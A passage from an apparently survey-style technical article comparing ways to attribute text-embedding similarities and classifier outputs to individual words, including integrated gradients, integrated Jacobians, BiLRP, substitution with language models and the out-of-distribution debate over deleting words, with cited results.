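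The documents' embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only as an online service. The group's own gradient method therefore wouldn't work on that map, but deletion would.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be misleading because it measures the slope at a single point. Suppose an output equals the strength of a word up to 1 and stays at 1 for any greater strength. If the word's strength is 2, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Yet removing the word would lower the output from 1 to 0.

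Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, address this by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input r, which should contain no information, to the actual input a. The score for input number i is

(aᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is how much the output would fall without the word. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to f(a) − f(r), the difference between the output for the text and the output for the reference.

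This also makes the method more like deletion, because it compares the text with a version that has no words rather than with one that is almost identical. The points along the path are blends of a word's vector and the reference, which no real text produces, so the objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs applies to this method too.

### Why similarity involves pairs of words

Integrated gradients give scores to single words, whereas Opitz and colleagues want scores for pairs of words when the output is a similarity. The reason is easiest to see with mean pooling. If one text has token vectors x₁ to xₙ and the other has y₁ to yₘ, the dot product of their embeddings is

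E(a) · E(b) = (1 / nm) × Σᵢⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ

where the sum runs over every pair of tokens, one from each text. Two sentences of 10 and 12 tokens have 120 such pairs. "Coffee" doesn't make a fixed contribution to this sum. It may contribute a lot if the other text mentions espresso, and little if the other text is about tax law. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, showed that the same is true of any similarity computed by multiplying two inputs by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results.

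The vectors in the products xᵢ · yⱼ come from the encoder's last layer, where each one already contains information from the surrounding words. A high product for "coffee" and "espresso" might therefore be due to their neighbours, so the products alone don't show what the words themselves contribute. Finding that out requires tracing the similarity back through the network, and researchers have developed two main ways of doing so.

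### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of texts. A Siamese encoder is one that embeds both texts in the same way and then compares the results. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference for each text. The researchers used a string of padding tokens, which are meaningless fillers, of the same length as the text.
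2. Move from the reference to the text in small steps. At each step, compute the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of every entry of the embedding with respect to every input number.
3. Average these tables to get the integrated Jacobian, J.
4. Combine the integrated Jacobians of the two texts a and b:

f(a, b) = Σᵢⱼ (a − r)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r)ⱼ

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of input numbers. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table with a row for each token in the first text and a column for each token in the second. In one example with a similarity of 0.82, the table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

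The scores in the table add up exactly to the similarity if every text has zero similarity to the reference. Ordinary encoders don't meet this condition. Möller and colleagues therefore subtracted the reference's embedding from every embedding, and replaced the cosine with the dot product because the cosine of a zero vector is undefined. Because these changes alter the similarities, the researchers had to retrain the encoder. The best adjusted encoder scored 85.9 out of 100 for agreement with human similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for its standard counterpart. The loss is small, but the explanation applies to the adjusted encoder and not the original one.

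According to Opitz and colleagues, a follow-up from 2024 applies the method to unmodified encoders and gives approximate scores that correlate well with the exact ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses this version with CLIP, an encoder that compares texts with images. In the unmodified case, the scores add up to

f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r)

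which is close to the similarity only if the last three terms are small or cancel out. Some encoders give even unrelated texts a high similarity, and for them these terms could be large.

The exact version also has a practical limit. More steps make the scores more accurate, and the error is easy to check by comparing the scores' total with the similarity. For the best encoder, 50 steps gave accurate scores for the token vectors at layer 9. Scores for the earliest layers, including the input words, had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps, the most the researchers could run. Much of their analysis therefore concerns later layers, where the token vectors already contain some information from the surrounding words. In another encoder, based on RoBERTa, the scores for the input words did settle.

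The proof covers only the total of the scores, though Möller and colleagues call the scores themselves provably correct and faithful. A method that assigned the whole similarity to the first pair of tokens would also have the right total. The method's division of the similarity among the pairs depends on the reference and the path, and a different reference could divide it differently.

Their results for 1,000 sentence pairs also show that short lists of important words can be misleading. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, so for many sentences the total was far from the actual similarity. It took at least 78% of all token pairs to get reliably close. At layer 11, 38% of the scores were negative. For example, "poorly" lowered the similarity of two sentences when it reversed the meaning of one of them.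 Scores based on the final token vectors missed this effect, and 95% of them were positive.

Single-word scores are still useful when pairwise scores are available. In the exact version, adding up a word's row in the table gives the same score that ordinary integrated gradients would give that word if the second text were kept fixed. The claim in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* that integrated gradients don't apply to such encoders is therefore too strong. But a single number, whether it comes from adding up a row or from deleting the word, doesn't show where the effect comes from. For example, a word that adds 0.3 through one word in the other text and subtracts 0.3 through another has a row total of zero, and only the table shows that it mattered.

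### BiLRP

The other method, BiLRP, by Eberle and colleagues, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with an output and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. LRP repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

BiLRP does this separately for each entry m of the embedding, in both texts. It then multiplies the results for each pair of tokens and adds them up:

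R(i, j) = Σₘ Rₘ(i) × R′ₘ(j)

A simpler method would use the gradient times the input in place of Rₘ. Eberle and colleagues avoid this because gradients become noisier as networks get deeper. They proved that the BiLRP scores add up to the similarity, but only for a simple network without biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its result. Their experiments used image networks and scans of historical astronomical tables.

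Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted BiLRP to text encoders. These encoders use attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the scores no longer add up to the similarity. To fix this, the researchers treated the attention weights as constants during the backward calculation. The total then comes close to the similarity, and biases account for the remaining gap. But the scores leave out any effect a word has by changing the attention weights, such as when "river" changes how much "bank" draws on other words. Deletion includes this effect because the encoder recomputes the weights for the shortened text.

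Unlike Liu, North and Faust, they tested their scores quantitatively. In one test, they trained a BERT-based encoder to count the nouns that two sentences have in common, so they knew in advance which word pairs should matter. They measured how closely each method's scores matched those pairs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, BiLRP scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for comparing token vectors directly and 0.62 for the method based on plain gradients. The result supports BiLRP if the encoder learned to match nouns, which seems likely because its counts were also accurate on new sentences.

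The other test used real sentence pairs and several encoders, including ones trained for text similarity. The researchers ranked the tokens of a sentence by their total scores, added them to the input one at a time, starting with the highest, and measured how far the embedding still was from that of the full sentence. The distance shrank fastest when BiLRP chose the tokens. This test is leave-one-out in reverse, and it uses embedding shifts to judge a method that works backward through the network. It also relies on sentence fragments, which are at least as unnatural as a sentence with one word missing.

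BiLRP can also reveal matches that deleting words would miss. Vasileiou and Eberle examined a version of BERT that had no training in text similarity and agreed poorly with human ratings. They found that some of the pairs that raised its similarity scores the most matched a noun in one sentence with the marker that BERT adds to the end of the other. Deleting words does not remove this marker, because BERT adds it to every text, including the edited ones.

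## The case for replacing words with plausible text

Gradient methods avoid broken sentences because they leave the text unchanged. Other researchers still remove words but fill the gap with plausible text, so that the result is a sentence somebody could have written. This is meant to avoid the out-of-distribution problem.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, use an imaginary sentiment classifier to explain the worry about deleting words. The classifier labels every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which it labels as negative, but deleting any other word the grammar requires would also change the label to negative. Many words in a positive sentence would therefore seem important, and many in a negative sentence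 would seem unimportant, regardless of their meaning.

### Averaging over substitutes

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed almost the same remedy as Harbecke and Alt. It has four steps:

1. Hide one word and use a masked language model, which has learned to guess hidden words from their context, to get a probability for each possible substitute. Both studies used BERT.
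2. Put each substitute in the gap and run the classifier on the new sentence.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each substitute by its probability.
4. Compare the average with the output for the original sentence.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

f(d without w) ≈ Σᵥ p(v) × f(d with v in place of w)

where f is the classifier's output, v runs over the substitutes, and p(v) is the probability of v given the rest of the text.

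In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Blanking the second comma lowered this to 89.0%, which would suggest that the comma makes the sentence more positive. Replacing the comma with "a" barely changed the probability (97.7%). Replacing it with "not" lowered the probability to 45.7%, but BERT gave "not" only a 0.2% chance of appearing there, so it hardly affects the average across replacements.

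BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so averaging over all of them would take that many classifier runs per word. Kim and colleagues ignored substitutes with a probability below 1 in 100,000. This left 791 substitutes on average and barely changed the scores.

Replacing a word with plausible text scores the word against its likely alternatives. In reviews where "bit" softened "disappointing", the method correctly scored "bit" as making the review less negative, because alternatives such as "very" are harsher. Blanking the word didn't show this effect. Harbecke and Alt give a more debatable example, a review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Only their method gave "forced" a high score. BERT's substitutes included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", many of which turned the classification positive. But deleting "forced" made little difference, so the negative classification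 didn't depend on it. The high score shows that a different word in that place could have changed the classification.

The scores also depend on the language model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score for "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score for "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier was the same both times, so part of each score reflected BERT's predictions rather than the classifier.

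Harbecke and Alt compared their scores with those from deletion. The average correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The methods understandably disagree most when the classifier is meant to detect bad grammar. The correlations can't show which method is right, though, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general test for explanations.

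### Adapting the average to embeddings

Both studies explained classifiers. The following version for embeddings is an untested adaptation made here, not a method from either paper. It embeds the text once with each substitute and averages the resulting vectors:

Ē(d without w) = Σᵥ p(v) × E(d with v in place of w)

The embedding shift is then E(d) − Ē(d without w).

This shift measures something different from the shift after a deletion. In the simplified mean-pooling case from earlier, deleting a word with vector x from a text of n tokens shifts the embedding by (x − E(d)) / (n − 1). Replacing it shifts the embedding by

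(x − ȳ) / n

where ȳ is the weighted average of the substitutes' vectors. Deletion therefore compares the word with the whole text, while replacement compares it with other words that would fit the gap. In an article about rivers, "river" may lie close to the average of the text and score low when deleted. It could still score high when replaced, if the likely alternatives belong to other topics.

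Averaging vectors can make a word seem unimportant, because substitutes that push the embedding in opposite directions may cancel out and leave the average close to the original. Averaging the distances instead avoids this but loses the direction. For classifiers, Harbecke and Alt propose measuring how widely the output varies across the substitutes. This shows how much the output depends on what fills the position, rather than the effect of the original word.

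### The problem with predictable words

The original word is usually one of the substitutes, and putting it back changes nothing. If its probability is p, the formula for the shift becomes

E(d) − Ē(d without w) = (1 − p) × average shift over the other substitutes

A word that the language model can guess with 98% confidence gets only 2% of the score it would get if the average excluded that word.

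The main objection to input marginalisation in *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) is that words BERT can easily guess score close to zero, whatever their effect on the classifier. In a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 97.9% and "stone" 97.6%, and both words scored close to zero. They still did after the researchers replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, so the scores depended on almost nothing in the classifier. Such words are common. Across three collections, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49%, 59% and 65% of the time, and its average confidence in those correct guesses was above 80%.

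A supporter could reply that these low scores are right, because Harbecke and Alt describe a word's score as the value of the information it adds, and "stepping" adds little if the rest of the sentence gives it away. But the classifier doesn't necessarily recover everything that a language model can recover from the context. An encoder might depend heavily on the word "stepping" and produce a very different embedding for "a good stone", and an explanation of the encoder should reveal this dependence.

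Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem. Pham and colleagues point out that the remaining substitutes for a predictable word are all very unlikely, so the edited text would again be something nobody would write.

### Testing substitution against deletion

Kim and colleagues reported that their method beat blanking. They replaced the highest-scoring words in a sentence one by one, up to 20% of the sentence, and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell (lower scores are better). But they used BERT to choose the replacements, as their method does. Pham and colleagues ran the test with and without BERT's replacements, and also included ordinary deletion, which the original study had left out.

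| Test | Deletion | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, deleting words | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Film reviews, replacing words | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| Sentence pairs, deleting words | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| Sentence pairs, replacing words | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method won when the test edited text the way that method does, so neither version of the test can show which method is better.

Pham and colleagues therefore tested the methods by retraining. They deleted the top 10% of words from every film review and trained five new classifiers on what was left. If a method finds the words that matter, the new classifiers should do badly. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with words chosen by deletion, 76.2% with words chosen by input marginalisation, and 89.2% with words chosen at random. The difference between deletion and input marginalisation was statistically significant, but not when the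 researchers removed 20% or 30% of the words, or when they used BERT to fill the gaps.

Deletion also agreed better than input marginalisation with the words people had highlighted as important. On a scale from 0 to 1, deletion scored 0.53 against 0.52 for film reviews, and 0.23 against 0.09 for reading-comprehension passages of about 300 tokens. Input marginalisation may do worse on long passages because missing words are easier to guess there. However, human highlights, like human keyphrases, are only weak evidence of faithfulness.

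One weakness of these comparisons is that Pham and colleagues averaged over only the ten most likely substitutes to save time. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those from the original method. For "not" in one negative review, the score was 0.81 with the original method and 0.35 with the shorter list. Their results give no reason to prefer input marginalisation to deletion, but the full version might do somewhat better.

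They attribute the result to how little harm removing one word does. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on the long passages. If deleting a single word rarely confuses a classifier, replacing it with a natural substitute can't help much.

LIME, a popular method for explaining classifiers, makes many copies of a text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and fits a simple formula in which every word adds a fixed amount to the output. On average, each copy loses half its words, and accuracy on these copies was 16 to 26 points lower than on the full texts. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's best guesses, LIME became better at finding the words that mattered. After they removed the 30% of words this version ranked highest and retrained the classifier, accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary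 LIME. Agreement with human highlights didn't improve.

Natural substitutes therefore seem to help when an edit removes many words at once, at least with BERT classifiers. They could be useful in searches for minimal sets of words, like the one Martens and Provost ran.

### Removing only what the grammar allows

Another way to get readable text is to delete only the parts that a sentence can do without. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called LLM Analyzer that does this. A parser first works out which words depend on which. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", the tool can delete the adjective "intense" but not the subject. It must delete "in" and "neck" together, because neither makes sense without the other. If it deletes "pain",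 it also deletes everything that describes it.

The tool was tested on 1,000 sentences from each of five collections, including medical questions, legislation and news. It typically produced about 46 shortened versions of a sentence, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of these versions. Processing a sentence took 0.7 seconds on a laptop. The tool explains the answers of large language models, but its edits only change the text, so they would work just as well with an encoder.

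If every deletion must leave a grammatical sentence, some words never get their own score. In "She sat on the bank of the river", "bank" could only be deleted together with "on", so the score would belong to the phrase. That may be acceptable, since readers often think in phrases, but it doesn't show what "bank" contributes. The grammar checker also doesn't detect sentences that are grammatical but odd.

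### Edits by large language models

BERT is good at filling one gap in a sentence but less suited to filling many. Researchers have since turned to large language models, which can rewrite whole sentences fluently.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps that LIME creates. Claude must leave all the other words unchanged. This is meant to improve on an earlier method, LLiMe, which paraphrases freely and so changes several things at once. Claude writes 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the classifier's label and half meant to change it.

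The test of LIME-LLM used 150 short texts and BERT classifiers, and measured how often words that people had highlighted scored higher than other words. Random scores would give 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.68 on film reviews, 0.63 on hateful or offensive posts and 0.60 on ungrammatical sentences. Integrated gradients scored 0.67, 0.58 and 0.54, and free paraphrasing scored 0.44, 0.48 and 0.39.

Ordinary LIME scored 0.51, 0.34 and 0.26 on the three tasks. Broken text, which Mihaila and colleagues blame for these scores, can't be the whole explanation, because noise alone would bring the scores close to 0.5, not far below it. SHAP, which also deletes words but averages over combinations of them in a different way, scored between 0.52 and 0.54 on all three. SHAP is therefore a better baseline for judging the benefit of fluent text, and LIME-LLM still outperforms it.

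More seriously, Claude's own judgement enters the explanation. The method preferentially masks words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and Claude then looks for replacements that would change the label. Claude probably knows which words people consider important, so the explanations could score well against human highlights even if the classifier relied on other words. An embedding also has no label to change, so half of the method would need a new goal.

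Removing words sometimes works better than replacing them, even when a capable language model writes the replacements. In *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) studied which words in a prompt shape a chatbot's response. They removed words, replaced them with neutral alternatives written by GPT-4o mini, or replaced them with antonyms, and used a text embedding model to measure how much the response changed. Removal was best at finding the word that made a prompt harmful. Deleting the word it identified cut the success rate of attacks on the chatbot Mistral-7B from 46% to 24%, compared with 28% for the word identified by neutral replacement. For finding the word behind a review's sentiment, the best method depended on the chatbot.

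Language models also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the reward model appeared to penalize reviews for beginning with a vowel.

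Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting each review twice. GPT-4o turns the first rewrite back into a review that begins with a vowel, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other. Neither contains typos, so the false effect disappears. In the example, both scored −5.6. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. The same method could work for embeddings. But it assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effects simply add to the effect under study. These assumptions may not hold for an encoder, where each word can alter the vectors of all the others.

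### Deleting, masking and replacing "not"

An invented review, "The film is not good", shows how much the choice of edit matters. The output is the review's similarity to the text "A great film", and the score for "not" is the original similarity minus the similarity after the edit. The substitutes are "very" (40% probability, 0.94 similarity), "not" itself (30%, 0.70), "quite" (20%, 0.88) and "never" (10%, 0.68).

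| Invented numbers | Edited text | Similarity | Score for "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | The film is not good | 0.70 | |
| Delete | The film is good | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Mask | The film is ___ good | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Replace | Average over the four substitutes | 0.83 | −0.13 |

Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence that makes the opposite claim, so the objection about broken text doesn't apply. The score of −0.20 measures the effect of denying that the film is good. Masking indicates that there is a word in the gap but not which one, so the score of −0.08 measures the effect of identifying that word as "not". Replacement compares "not" with the words that people usually write there. One of them is "not" itself, so the score is closer to zero than the −0.19 that the other three words alone would give.

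Someone who wants to know whether an encoder registers negation should therefore delete the negating word. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) adds to the evidence that many encoders register negation poorly. It compares a headline about polar bears and obesity with a paraphrase and a negation of it. The paraphrase should be much more similar to the headline than the negation is, but most of the embedding models fail this test.

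*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) partly defends the encoders. In all 180 initial comparisons, reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it did, but the reversals kept most of the original words and the restatements kept very few. In controlled comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 cases. A small shift after deleting "not" may therefore partly reflect how little of the text has changed, and the fairest comparison is with the shifts from deleting other single words in the same sentence.

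## Whether a text with missing words is foreign to the model

Replacing words instead of deleting them is worthwhile only if text with missing words gives misleading results. Critics of deletion give three reasons to think it does: a model's output may change because the text is strange rather than because information is missing, the output may stay the same when the text has become meaningless, and the size of the change may depend partly on chance. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, and much of it from edits far larger than deleting one word.

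### Strangeness and lost information

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) studied the first problem in image classifiers. Their network correctly labelled 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to label the photographs, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

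Hooker and colleagues concluded that a fair test of an attribution method must include retraining. Their "remove and retrain" procedure removes the inputs that a method ranks highest and trains new models on what is left. In this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Pham and colleagues later used the same procedure to compare deletion with substitution.

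Retraining can also make important words look unimportant, because if two words carry the same information, the new model can use one when the other is gone. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore remove words in stages, retraining the model and ranking the remaining words again each time. They tested four attribution methods on eight text collections and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results from classifiers to encoders.

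Retraining is also unsuitable for explaining an existing encoder. For example, a search company may want to know why the encoder behind its index produced a particular embedding, but a retrained encoder may depend on different words.

### Confident answers to meaningless text

The second problem makes words look less important than they are. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was cut to the single word "did".

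This was typical. Questions about passages shrank to 2.27 words on average, and the second sentences in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, shrank to 1.50. People scored 80.58 out of 100 on the full passage questions but only 31.72 on the shortened ones. When Feng and colleagues showed people these shortened texts next to ones made by removing words at random, people preferred each about half the time.

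In one example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage described two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos". Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed, so leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a low score. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this rather than the explanation, because the model's answer did hardly depend on the word, and a supporter of deletion can agree with them.

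They also found that the ranking of the words sometimes changed completely after they removed a word that seemed not to matter. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one removal. We can learn little from a ranking this unstable about how the words work together, even if each score is accurate.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models further to make low-confidence predictions on the remnants. The average remnant of a question about a passage grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, and accuracy on complete questions did not fall.

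An embedding has no confidence score, so this result doesn't directly apply to encoders. The equivalent for an encoder would be a meaningless fragment with nearly the same embedding as the full text. If encoders produce such embeddings, a small shift in the embedding after a deletion would not show that the text had kept its meaning.

### Scores that depend on chance

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong with inputs unlike those the model was trained on. They argue that when part of the input to a single trained model is removed and everything else stays the same, the removal must have caused any change in the output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

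This reply supports deletion as an experiment on the encoder, but Hase and colleagues think there is a better objection. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its training data. If the model was not trained on texts with gaps, its response to them depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers training started from and the settings its designers chose. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", meaning that it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

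Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain its output for "great", one replaces the word with a mask and compares the two outputs. The training data contained no masks, so the output for the mask is largely arbitrary. For example, two training runs might both give "great" a 95% probability of being positive, while one gives the mask 50% and the other 90% (these numbers are invented). "Great" would then score 45 points in the first run and 5 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word. Deleting the word would cause the same problem here, since it would leave an empty text.

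The argument is convincing for inputs like this one, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for ordinary sentences. Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when words are missing, not how much a word's score varies between training runs.

### Comparing five ways to remove words

For this experiment, Hase and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging the relationship between the sentences in SNLI. They trained each combination ten times from different random starting points. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from each test example in five ways:

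- **Attention masking** leaves the token in place but prevents the other tokens from drawing on it.
- **A mask token** takes the place of the missing token.
- **Deletion** takes the token out and closes the gap.
- **A zero vector** replaces the token's vector at the start of the network.
- **Input marginalisation** fills the gap with BERT's guesses and combines the results.

Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion scored up to 4.72 points lower than attention masking. With RoBERTa on SNLI, deletion was not among the top two methods, and the third-best method trailed the best by up to 5.48 points, so deletion trailed by at least that much at that level of removal. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector scored up to 10.45 points lower than the mask token. Input marginalisation was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

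The last result is surprising because input marginalisation is meant to produce natural text. The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten random selections of tokens from each example and took the majority answer. Input marginalisation was so slow that they used only one selection. A majority vote cancels out some mistakes, so the comparison favoured the other methods. BERT also has little context for its guesses when half or more of a sentence is missing, and a fluent but wrong guess can mislead a classifier more than a gap does.

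Hase and colleagues use the fall in accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the edited text is to the model. Every method removed the same proportion of tokens, so they attribute any difference between methods to unfamiliarity. But the methods don't preserve the same information. A mask shows where a word is missing, and attention masking keeps the other tokens' positions unchanged, while deletion leaves no trace of the gap. Some of deletion's lower accuracy could therefore be due to lost information rather than unfamiliarity.

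Accuracy can also stay high on very strange text. The models in the study by Feng and colleagues gave the same answers to one-word remnants as to full questions, so their accuracy did not fall. By Hase and colleagues' measure, those remnants would count as completely familiar.

### Training models on texts with gaps

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training to make texts with missing words familiar to the model. They add a copy of each training example that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. They tested this with BERT on SNLI, using every removal method except input marginalisation. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Across six text collections, accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points.

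For one collection of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence the most. Averaged over several amounts of removal, confidence fell by 55.78 points with ordinary training and by 31.62 points with Counterfactual Training. The researchers take this as evidence that unfamiliar text exaggerates the effect of removing words.

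The fall may also be smaller because Counterfactual Training teaches a model to give the same answer when most of the words are gone, so the model may have learned to rely less on any particular word. Hase and colleagues reply that a well-trained model would base its answer on whatever evidence remains and be less certain when important words might be missing. That describes an ideal model, and they acknowledge that the training may not entirely remove the influence of chance.

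Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed a similar method and a way to check whether it works. Their "masked fine-tuning" leaves half of the examples in each training batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. In tests with RoBERTa on 16 text collections, average accuracy on intact texts did not fall, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

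One simple check is to mask every token in a text. Only the text's length is left, so a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with masked fine-tuning met this standard, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which shows that the masks led them to wrong predictions.

For partly masked texts, there is no such obvious standard, so Madsen and colleagues used a statistical test called MaSF:

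1. Run texts that were not used for training through the model, masked at random as in training, and record the usual range of each number inside the network.
2. Mask the words that an attribution method ranks highest in another set of texts, run those through the model, and check how unusual the internal numbers are.
3. Combine the results into a p-value, the probability of seeing numbers at least this unusual if the masked texts were familiar. A value below 5% counts as out-of-distribution.

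Masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning, with a few exceptions when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the test having been given few such texts. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because a text that passes may still be foreign to the model.

Once the model was used to masked words, Madsen and colleagues compared attribution methods by masking the highest-ranked words and measuring how much further performance fell than when they masked random words. On film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6 and integrated gradients scored 31.8. On an artificial reasoning task, both scored about 40. The test favours leave-one-out because both work by masking tokens. Still, the film review result suggests that leave-one-out can be very effective when the model is used to masked words.

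### How much applies to embedding models

Deleting one word is a much milder edit than those in most of these experiments. An SNLI example is about 24 words long, so even the lightest removal in the experiment by Hase and colleagues took out about five words. When Pham and colleagues deleted single words, their classifiers lost little accuracy. Deleting one word from a 500-word document affects only one sentence.

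Deleting one word makes a text only slightly strange to the model, but it also shifts the embedding only slightly, so the strangeness could still account for a large part of the shift. If every deletion added the same amount of strangeness to the shift, the ranking of the words would stay the same. But deleting a noun may break the sentence when deleting an adjective doesn't, which would make nouns look more important than they are.

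Changing only the capitalization of a text can move its embedding, even though no information is missing. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well embedding models find fact-checks for edited claims. Changing the capitals made retrieval noticeably worse for models that treat "apple" and "Apple" as different tokens, and hardly affected the others. Deleting the first word of a sentence can leave it starting with a small letter, so with a case-sensitive encoder it would be sensible to capitalize the new first word.

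In the same study, two encoders built from large language models, SFR-Embedding-Mistral and NV-Embed-V2, were more robust to the edits than encoders based on the older BERT and T5 models. *When Claims Evolve* suggests that their larger size is the reason. They may also be less affected by a missing word, but these results concern retrieval after other kinds of edit and don't show how far a deletion would move an embedding or why.

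The remedies are harder to apply to these encoders. Masked fine-tuning relies on a mask token, which models like BERT and RoBERTa were trained with but most generative language models lack. Madsen and colleagues suggest telling an instruction-following model that "REDACTED" marks missing content. Some encoders accept an instruction before the text, so this might work for embeddings too, but it would measure the effect of hiding a word rather than deleting it.

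### Encoders that train on texts with gaps

Some encoders have already seen texts with missing words. Many encoders learn through contrastive training, which uses pairs of texts that should have similar embeddings. For a text with embedding a and a partner with embedding p, the training tries to minimise

loss = −log [ exp(cos(a, p) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(a, pⱼ) / τ) ]

where the sum runs over the partners of all the texts in the batch and τ is a fixed number. The loss is low when a text is close to its own partner and far from the others. A cheap way to make a partner is to alter the text itself, for example by deleting some of its words.

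Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained Contriever, a search encoder based on BERT, on texts with missing words. They took two random stretches of the same document and deleted each token with a probability of 10%. On seven search collections, adding the deletions raised the average score from 32.2 to 33.8 out of 100, with gains on six of the seven. The objection that a text with one missing word is out of distribution therefore has little force for Contriever.

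Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) tried deletion in *SimCSE* and rejected it. Their method embeds the same sentence twice while dropout, a standard training technique, sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero. The two slightly different embeddings serve as the training pair. The table gives a score out of 100 for how well the similarities from each version of the training matched human ratings.

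| How the training changed the sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| No change to the words (dropout only) | 82.5 |
| Replace one word with a synonym | 77.4 |
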